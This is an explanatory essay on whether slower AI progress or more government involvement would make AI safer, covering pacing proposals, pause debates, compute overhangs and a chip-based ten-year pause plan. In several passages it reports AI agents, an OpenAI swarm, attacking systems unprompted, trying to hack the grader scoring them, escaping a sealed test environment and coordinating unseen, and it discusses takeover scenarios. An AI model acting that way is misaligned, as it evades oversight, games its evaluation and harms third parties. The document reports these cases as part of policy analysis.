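# Would More Government Involvement or a Slower Pace Make AI Safer? The Arguments Over Direction

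## What the two questions ask

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well disagree about two policy questions: whether governments should take a larger or smaller part in its development, and whether slower or faster progress would be safer. Well-informed people disagree about the direction of change, whereas in most policy disputes the parties agree on the direction and argue about the amount. Some think a slower pace would lower the chance of disaster and others think it would raise it, and opinion is similarly divided on government involvement.

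Both questions are mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. Development starts with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Developers also work on alignment, which means making the system pursue what they and its users intend, but they do not always succeed. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance.

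Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their more capable successors. A limited version already exists. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the full version, a model would build its successor with no human taking part. Amodei thinks that today's AI cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. This matters to both questions because, if machines do the research, each generation could shorten the wait for the next, and a law that takes two years to pass might describe technology no longer in use.

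### Being unsure of a sign

The sign of an effect is whether a change helps or harms on balance, regardless of how large the effect is. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to give an elderly patient a blood thinner, which makes a stroke less likely and a dangerous bleed more likely. If the doctor doubted only how much good the drug would do, she would prescribe it. But the patient has had several falls, and the doctor cannot tell which of the two effects is larger. She does not know whether to prescribe the drug, and a larger dose might do more harm.

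If one person believes a policy would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by between one and five percentage points, and another believes its effect could be anything from a cut of three points to a rise of two, the first is unsure of the size of the effect and the second is unsure of its sign. The second person can still have a best guess and act on it, but has more reason to look for evidence first and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

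Suppose a careful AI developer is three months ahead of a careless one. A new rule makes the careful developer test its models for longer, while the careless one ignores the rule or works in a country where it does not apply. If the tests take two extra months, the careful developer still finishes a month earlier, with a safer model. If they take four, the careless developer finishes a month earlier, and the most powerful model in the world is one that nobody has tested properly. Somewhere between two and four months of extra testing, the rule stops making AI safer and starts making it more dangerous. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei making the same point about countries. Amodei says democracies can slow down by about as much as their lead over China, and beyond that Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

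Even this assumes that the careless developer makes its own progress, when it may learn a good deal from the careful one's finished models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* contains an estimate that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. On those figures, holding back American models would slow Chinese developers too, so the simple account in which the careless developer overtakes the careful one needs correcting.

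A disagreement about sign usually comes from a disagreement about facts of this kind. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* calls them "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine what sort of problem AI poses for those who would govern it. Some are technical, such as whether extra months of testing find the faults that matter. Others concern the developers, and the most important of these are who is in second place and how far behind they are. Whether the rule can reach that second developer is a parameter of governance. Two people who make different assumptions about these parameters can reach opposite signs even if neither makes a logical error.

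### What counts as safer

"Safety outcomes" refers to how likely AI is to cause catastrophe through loss of control, misuse, war or extreme concentration of power. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Misuse means that an AI system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm, such as attacking a power grid or building a biological weapon. War is a risk because competition over AI could help start a conflict between major powers, or AI weapons could make one more destructive. Extreme concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain control over everyone else that nobody can check or undo.

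A policy can lower one of these risks and raise another. Centralisation is the clearest example. If a government merged several frontier projects into one, the merged project would have no domestic rivals and could take more time over alignment, but very few people would control a very powerful technology. Publishing models for anyone to download spreads power widely but gives criminals the same tools as everyone else. Regulation can also raise concerns about concentrated power. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's legislative proposals cover aligning AI at length but don't address aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

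The effect of a policy on safety is therefore roughly the sum of its effects on the different risks. Suppose centralisation would cut the risk from loss of control by two percentage points. It would make the world safer if it raised the risk from concentrated power by only one point, but more dangerous if it raised that risk by three. Two people could agree on the first number and still disagree about whether centralisation would make the world safer.

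Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but it enters the sum only if it leads to one of the four catastrophes. The sum also leaves out the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slower pace might lead to many more losses of this kind. Even if a slower pace would be safer, whether it would be worthwhile overall is a separate question.

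### What can go faster or slower

Pace means how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems improve. In practice, people who argue about it have in mind several things that can change independently: when dangerous systems arrive, how fast capability rises around that point, and how fast companies deploy their systems.

If the first model able to cause a catastrophe appears four years from now, the time researchers have to study similar models depends on how capability grows until then. If it climbs steadily, they spend the last year working with models only a little weaker than the dangerous one. If progress stalls for three and a half years and then covers the whole distance in six months, they have much less time with such models. A policy might also delay the dangerous model by a year but make the final climb steeper, and anyone judging that policy would have to decide which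 change matters more.

Deployment is different again, because a company can finish a model without releasing it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model from February to June 2026, while the capability already existed inside the company. ChinaTalk does not count a longer wait before release as pacing, because the wait alone does not slow the growth of capabilities.

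The measures Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 happen to address each part. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which may delay the arrival of more capable systems. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and will make up some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic also waits 14 days before it lets a new, more capable model help develop later ones, except on safety work, which makes the climb slightly less steep. Anthropic has also restricted deployment by holding some newer models back from general release until it can better detect misuse.

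Pacing means slowing frontier progress so that safety work can keep up, while a pause halts some or all frontier training or deployment for a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### What governments can do

Government involvement is any use of state power over AI development. A state can gather and share information about AI, including information it requires companies to report. It can regulate developers by setting binding rules. It can buy AI systems and, as a large customer, influence what companies build. It can fund research, chip factories or safety testing. It can also own and run a developer, or take a share in one.

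A proposal can include some of these forms without the others. Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* recommends four of the five: mandatory incident reporting, oversight of training for only the strongest models, more use of AI within the federal government, and more money for neglected research. It also recommends deregulating energy production and data centre construction so that the United States keeps its lead. The playbook therefore favours more government involvement in some areas and less in others.

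"More regulation" could mean very different policies, and some could make AI safer while others make it less safe. A mild rule might only require developers to assess the risks of a new model. Amodei goes further and would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk were unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems beyond human abilities and, Casar argues, beyond human control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

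Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described a dilemma for policymakers about timing. They understand the main risks poorly, so early rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but if they move too slowly, they may tolerate a high level of risk.

Governments can also speed up or slow down AI development. In late 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing power to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases because it lacked advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In November President Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, as part of his push to win the AI race, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize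 U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

### Two questions, four combinations

Whether government should be more involved in AI is a separate question from whether development should slow down, since governments can speed it up and companies can slow it down. The table gives an example of each combination from 2026.

| | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| A state acts | The US restricts rented computing power, and Zhipu reportedly delays its models, in the account of Tom's Hardware | The US president threatens to punish companies that build data centres abroad, in the account of the L.A. Times |
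| Companies act by themselves | Anthropic puts off pretraining by at least six weeks, in the account of UA.News | Google releases four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, in the account of Freedom Bunker |

The same administration appears in both cells of the top row because it uses state power both to slow Chinese AI and to try to speed up American AI. In the bottom row, two companies in the same country behaved differently, though no law required them to.

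The examples fit the table only roughly. Google's run of releases is stronger evidence about deployment than about how fast its underlying capabilities grew. Anthropic's delay is hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date. Anthropic also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, so one company can belong in two cells of the table in the same month.

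The two questions are distinct, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses could endanger everyone, and that some kinds of agreement between competitors would need government support to be legal. Someone who accepts this and wants a slower pace has a reason to want more government involvement, but someone who wants the same slower pace and expects governments to treat AI as a race between nations could oppose greater involvement.

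### The position in December 2026

Heads of leading American laboratories now call for pacing AI development. Amodei did so in September and again in November, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", though neither he nor Altman endorsed Amodei's whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). The US administration has refused to slow development. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*), and his government has relied on an accord whose signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). China's minister of state security has warned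 of six main risks from AI, including one to the political regime, but China rejects American calls to slow down, Rao (2026) reported in September in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Senior Chinese AI experts have since repeated the refusal, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

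## The case that slower progress is safer

The argument for slowing down is that AI systems may become more capable faster than people learn to make them safe. Companies build frontier models in generations, and each generation helps to build the next. Before moving on, a company needs to find out how its newest model behaves, correct what is wrong, and check whether the same methods are likely to work on a stronger model. If the next generation arrives before the company has finished, the unsolved problems carry over into a system that can do more damage.

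Suppose each generation of a company's AI models needs nine months of safety work. If a new generation arrives every year, the company can finish in time. If one arrives every six months, the company falls three months further behind each time, and after four generations it is a year behind. It could catch up by slowing down or by doing safety work faster, so the case for slowing down is strongest if safety work is hard to speed up.

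The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a detailed version of the argument in 2026, in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity. He uses the term "capability restraint" for holding back AI capabilities for safety, whether by one actor or many. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. He thinks these systems will still need time, since they too will get further in two years than in two months.

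Some opponents of restraint accept that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only if it holds AI back. Carlsmith writes that in those scenarios, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This criticism doesn't apply to people who think loss of control is a fantasy, since they can reject restraint without contradiction.

Opponents can reply that restraint might fail in those scenarios and do harm in all the others. If restraint is necessary in one scenario out of ten and succeeds in one attempt out of five, trying it everywhere prevents disaster in 2% of cases, and the harm it does in the other 98% counts against it. So the challenge doesn't settle whether a slowdown would help or harm overall. It works better as an argument for having the option to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Having the option has fewer downsides than an actual slowdown,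 and nobody has to use it unless the evidence gets worse.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Even during a perfectly run slowdown, people would go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith compares these deaths and risks with the gain from extra safety work.

Suppose superintelligence built today has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, one more year of safety work would lower that chance by *r*, and the chance of disaster from other causes during that year is *h*. Building today goes well with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting a year goes well with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *p* + *r*), because the world must first avoid those other disasters. When *h* is small, waiting is better if *r* is greater than about *h*(1 − *p*).

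Carlsmith puts *h* at about 0.75% for an individual, since some 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and at 0.1% for civilisation. If *p* is 20%, a year's delay has to lower *p* by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit the average living person, but by only about 0.08 points to improve civilisation's chances. Carlsmith's rough threshold is a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 point a year. He thinks a slowdown would easily exceed this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

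The same arithmetic counts against some advocates of restraint. If the whole risk from AI were 1%, civilisation would lose about as much from a ten-year delay at 0.1% a year as it could possibly gain. Carlsmith criticises people who would pause even at that level of risk, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumed. He also stresses that the model is idealised, since it assumes that everyone obeys the slowdown and that it ends when it should. In practice he worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and he accepts that these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefit.

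### Laws and defences adapt slowly

A second reason to want more time, which has little to do with alignment research, is that political institutions move slowly while AI improves quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

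Slower progress could also give cyber defenders more time to prepare. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that human slowness used to leave useful gaps between one model and the next, when researchers could probe the new model's abilities and everyone else could strengthen their systems. Hammond thinks the gaps are already too short, leaving defenders little time, for example, before someone publishes a free equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos. He would like companies to agree on artificial "buffers" between large jumps in capability.

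This argument holds even if alignment succeeds, because a perfectly obedient model could still help a criminal find flaws in a hospital's network, and the hospital would need time to repair them. But it supports a milder measure than slowing capabilities, since defenders would gain some of the same time if a company let them use a finished model before its general release. Early access for defenders would not address the risk of a model acting against its own developer.

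A slowdown could also leave the world in a dangerous position for longer. Carlsmith notes that the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise while AI spreads the relevant skills and defences lag behind. He counts this as a reason for any pause to come earlier.

### How the view developed

In 2022, few people who feared AI talked about slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) described a community that had spent years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing down as too ambitious. She thought the community should hold both projects to the same standard. She left open whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

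Grace also disputed the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. Her examples of restraint include nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. These cases are good evidence that societies hold back valuable technologies, and the vaccine case shows how much harm this can do. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that forgoes cloning does not expect to lose a war as a result. Grace partly answers this objection by arguing that genetically modifying humans could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement.

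In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Many sympathisers doubted that six months would help. The blog Planned Obsolescence favoured slowing down immediately and slowing down more later, but pointed out that OpenAI might be the only company able to train a more powerful model within six months, so a pause could let its rivals catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that the organisers of a debate on pausing later that year could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version, because people had signed the letter as a compromise between positions they preferred. Amodei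 also now says that a pause then made little sense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. They compared the effort required to the Second World War, in which, according to Carlsmith, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, argues that a ban could be enforceable because only a few suppliers can support the production of advanced AI chips, which would leave inspectors few places to watch.

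By July 2026, a milder version had wide support inside the AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees had signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they wanted to be able to "buy time" if AI began to improve itself faster than institutions could understand or control. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, said they turned to governments because going slower would help, but no company or country is willing to stop by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, according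 to Fortune (2026).

The signatories disagreed widely about the danger. Among those Zvi quotes, Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction, or worse, at something like 40%. Dean Ball, another signatory, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence, and he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. So the letter is evidence that many people who build these systems want a way to slow down, but it gives little indication of when they would use it.

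### The Hugging Face incident

In September Amodei went further than the letter and wrote that companies must slow the pace. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second was that in July OpenAI's swarm of agents had carried out attacks nobody had requested, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

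The agents OpenAI was testing internally got out of an environment it had tried to seal off from the outside world, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. Amodei says individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Advocates of slowing down cite the incident more for the agents' worrying behaviour than for the damage. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic, and he mentions similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. If AI abilities grow quickly, the industry may not have long to correct such faults before they become much more dangerous.

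The incident is good evidence that safety practices had fallen behind capabilities at a leading AI developer. Zvi writes that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it noticed only after the attack. The incident is weaker evidence that a slower pace would have prevented it. Hammond blames inadequate monitoring and isolation for the recent incidents, and a company could improve both by spending more, without slowing its research. The case for slowing down is stronger if companies in a race will always neglect such precautions, or if nobody yet knows how to train the underlying behaviour out of the models.

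### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei's other reason depends on a factual claim that people can partly check. AI systems are certainly doing more of the research. An index Anthropic published in September 2026 shows that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures need some caution, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

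The models' abilities have also grown quickly. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of task the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, according to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's earlier evidence. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours. Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a test of code optimisation. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI's help with research and how much from extra chips and money.

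The evidence on the rate of progress itself is more modest. Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and others concluded that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring the next improvement at least as quickly, even without more people or chips.

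AI could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. For the speed to double, AI would have to take over at least half the work. This is only a rough guide, since the share of work Claude leads is not the same as the share of time it saves, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. But it shows why the effect could stay small for some time and then grow rapidly as the last human parts of the process disappear.

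Amodei's "drastically faster" is therefore a stronger claim than his own company's measurements support, unless he means a speed-up of less than double. Hammond, whom Zvi quotes, made an even bolder forecast in the summer. He extended the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. Google's four releases in about five weeks that autumn were fast, but far below that rate. Hammond suspected that companies would keep their newest models private by then, so public releases are not a complete test of his forecast.

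The basic argument for restraint holds even if AI progress doesn't accelerate, because capabilities can advance faster than safety work at a constant pace. Acceleration would make restraint more urgent, since if the feedback loop is close to sustaining itself, a way to slow AI development that takes three years to build may arrive too late. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues think the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities. They recommend preparing to slow down, but are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

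### A ban, a pause or a slower pace

People who accept the argument still want different policies. Supporters of a ban want all work towards superintelligence to stop, with no set date for resuming, until someone can show how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for such a ban. It treats a halt as the only acceptable answer to the danger of an AI takeover, in which AI systems might kill people to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

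Others want only a pause. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to halt frontier research temporarily while the industry builds the means to develop AI safely. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* lists options for American companies, starting with a mandatory temporary pause on improving capabilities, including those of models used only internally. Other options include requiring companies to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety work and to make a detailed case that a model is safe.

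Pacing is milder than a pause. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi quotes, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei would like the major powers to agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that build improved versions of themselves, though he ranks it among the hardest agreements to reach. Carlsmith favours repeated checks that would let developers advance to each new level of capability only once they met a safety standard.

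Much of the disagreement between people who want to slow AI development and people who want to ban it is about how useful today's models are for safety research. Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reason to keep developing models, but slowly. Someone who expects to learn little from today's models, or fears that alignment research will accidentally produce more powerful AI, has much more reason to want a ban.

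All three groups need rivals to slow down as well. Carlsmith thinks many people may be wrong to assume that this is hopeless because each side will always gain by racing. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country races and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is racing, your country has a reason to race too. If the competitor is holding back, racing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which is probably more than winning is worth. Each side then prefers to do whatever the other does, so both could go slowly if each trusted the other.

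An agreement to slow down will fail if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will race whatever the other does. President Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, so this may be true of the United States. Even if both governments feared AI, each would need a way to check that the other was slowing down.

### A ten-year pause built into chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how such checks could support a long pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. The plan relies on the difference between training, the computation that produces a model, and inference, which is running the finished model to answer questions.

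Under the plan, governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. These chips could run existing models efficiently, so businesses and the public could keep using AI. Even a large number of them would be of no practical use for training a new model. Some chips might have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. AI systems couldn't train new models on these chips either, which would block recursive self-improvement through training.

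Governments would meanwhile register existing training chips and check that nobody was using them to train frontier models. As inference-only chips became plentiful, the training chips would go out of service. In the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three members of the group say they think such a pause could last a decade or more. A country that wanted to resume frontier training late in the pause would first have to rebuild its stock of training chips, which would be slow and hard to hide.

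The researchers are confident partly because few companies can supply the necessary equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Cheating would also have to be on a huge scale to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and says that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. A country trying to surpass today's most advanced AI would have to divert at least as many chips as OpenAI used, while pretending to use them for something else.

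However, cheating could take fewer chips as training methods improve. If the number needed for a model like Astra halved every year, 100,000 would become about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten, which inspectors would find much harder to notice. The length of the pause depends heavily on the real rate, which might be slower because a pause would also give researchers fewer chances to test new methods at scale.

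The researchers acknowledge other difficulties. Governments would need a nearly complete count of existing chips, and the tools for verifying how chips are used are still under development. Companies that already own approved frontier models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so, but both currently refuse to slow down. The researchers therefore argue that a long pause could hold if both governments wanted one, but they have not shown that the governments ever will.

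It is also unclear how much safety research could continue. Carlsmith thinks restraint should mainly allow alignment research on real AI systems, and some of that research involves training them. The chip plan proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for work they had declared openly. Preserves that were too small might produce little progress on alignment in ten years, but large ones would hold the kind of computing power that the pause was supposed to keep out of use.

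## The case that slowing down can raise the risk

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that slowing down would make one more likely. In September 2023, six months after the open letter that called for a pause, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the question. West's announcement, *Debate series* (2023), listed three planned opening posts: David Manheim on how a pause could work, Thomas Larsen on a proposed policy, and Nora Belrose on the risks of a pause. Astral Codex Ten reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would make things better or worse.

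Most of the discussion was about Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause because governments don't halt most new technologies. A reader replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI's risk is significant has already met most of that burden. The reply is a good reason to consider a pause, but the size of the risk doesn't show that a pause would reduce it.

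Manheim became convinced that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. The most important predictions concern what happens when a pause ends, who obeys it, what researchers can learn during it, and how the public reacts.

### The jump when a pause ends

A ban on large training runs would not stop engineers from designing better chips or researchers from finding more efficient training methods. The unused improvements would build up into what is called an overhang, and companies could apply them all at once when the ban ended.

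Suppose better chips and methods together triple what a training budget buys each year. A company with a constant budget would get three times as much from next year's training run and nine times as much from the following year's. If governments halt large runs for two years and then lift the ban overnight, the company makes the whole ninefold gain in one step. Nobody will have studied a model in between, and the new one may have abilities its developers did not expect.

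A threefold gain in training efficiency each year is realistic. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which makes training 2.8 times as efficient each year, before any improvement in chips. The estimate ranges from five to 14 months, so the gain over two years could be anywhere from about threefold to 28-fold. Belrose considered only chips, whose performance for a given price had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, chips would improve 16-fold in ten years but less than twofold in two. Most of the overhang from a short pause would therefore come from better methods. Carlsmith expects those to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

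The simplest reply is that the ninefold gain would have come anyway. When the two years are up, the company is no further ahead than it would have been without the halt, and probably somewhat behind. The halt is dangerous because it ends in a sudden jump, and governments could make that jump less steep by lifting the ban gradually. If they allowed a threefold gain every six months, the company would catch up with its old path after two more years, in four steps instead of one.

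Belrose answered that a gradual release only partly solves the problem. In the example, the company still improves ninefold a year while it catches up, compared with threefold before the halt. Governments could limit the company to threefold a year permanently, but then the unused ninefold gain would never disappear, and anyone who broke the rules could use it immediately. She also doubted that governments would follow a careful schedule, because they would face pressure to lift the ban quickly once countries outside it began to catch up.

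Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this objection in response to Grace's 2022 essay on slowing down, and a gradual release doesn't address it. If the first misaligned AI able to attempt a takeover arrives after a long slowdown, it will have more powerful chips and more efficient methods to use, which would make a takeover easier. The chips would have improved by that date anyway, but without the slowdown the AI would have arrived earlier, when it had less to use. The slowdown is worthwhile only if alignment and society's defences improve by more than the AI's opportunities for takeover do.

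Nobody knows how large the jump would be. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel, and found none. The result is mildly reassuring, but engines and steel never improved as fast as computing does, so a pause in their use would have left much less to catch up on.

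### What became of the worry about spare chips

An early form of the overhang argument favoured hurrying. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* discussed when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, might arrive and how fast it would then "take off", or become far more capable. Many at OpenAI thought an early arrival and a slow take-off would be safest. They reasoned that if AGI came soon, there would be fewer spare chips for it to expand onto, so the take-off would be slower and people would have more time to learn how to make it safe.

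Grace described a related argument. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, a company that pushes ahead now will have to go more slowly later. Powerful AI would arrive on the same date, but researchers would have more time before then to work with systems nearly as strong. She found this plausible but thought it could easily be wrong. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued instead that progress compounds, so a small push early on can bring the first lethal system much closer, and that these pushes would add up if every safety researcher excused one.

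The case for hurrying has become weaker since 2023. It depended on many chips being spare, but leading developers now want more than they can get. GPT-6 Astra needed a huge number of chips, and Zhipu was reportedly delayed by a lack of them, which both suggest scarcity. OpenAI itself became one of the largest buyers of computing power, which encourages manufacturers to build more and is hard to reconcile with wanting AGI to arrive while chips are scarce.

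OpenAI also no longer expects AGI to arrive in a sudden breakthrough and now describes a continuous process of small improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. People who still fear a sudden jump are now more likely to expect it from AI systems that do AI research, which could make models much stronger on the chips companies already have. Carlsmith still lists overhangs among the possible harms of restraint, but not among his main worries.

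The end of a pause would still be dangerous even though chips are scarce. If companies are using nearly all their chips today, a halt to training would create spare capacity, and how much would depend on the design of the halt. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would leave chip-making unrestricted, as most proposals did in 2023. The ten-year chip plan would restrict hardware too, so there would be much less spare hardware when it ended, though better methods could still accumulate.

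### When only careful developers slow down

A voluntary pause appeals most to companies that already worry about safety. Astral Codex Ten gave this as a reason the six-month pause proposed in 2023 could have done harm, because the careful companies would have lost time relative to the others. Anthropic's six-week delay, in the same autumn as Google's run of releases, is consistent with this, though it was too short to change much.

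Laws can have the same flaw. Shah gives the example of a public campaign that leads to limits on computing power for companies trying to build AGI. The limits would bind companies that talk openly about AGI and employ safety teams, but might miss companies that dismiss AGI and say they only make useful tools, even if both were training similar models. Belrose expected companies to find loopholes in any definition of a frontier model, for instance by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than the legal threshold and using them more efficiently. She also predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs, perhaps remotely, with companies in countries that had not paused, and that illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad.

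The obvious remedy is a rule that covers every developer. Such a rule may even delay careful developers less than careless ones. If one company already tests each model for three months and another doesn't test at all, a law requiring three months of testing delays only the second. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about rules of this kind within one country, where the state can require every company to satisfy a neutral body before it takes a dangerous step. He thinks a government that bans something and seriously tries to enforce the ban usually deters most people, although the temptation to cheat would be stronger with AI than with most banned research. But a national law can't bind developers in other countries, and a badly drafted one will miss some at home.

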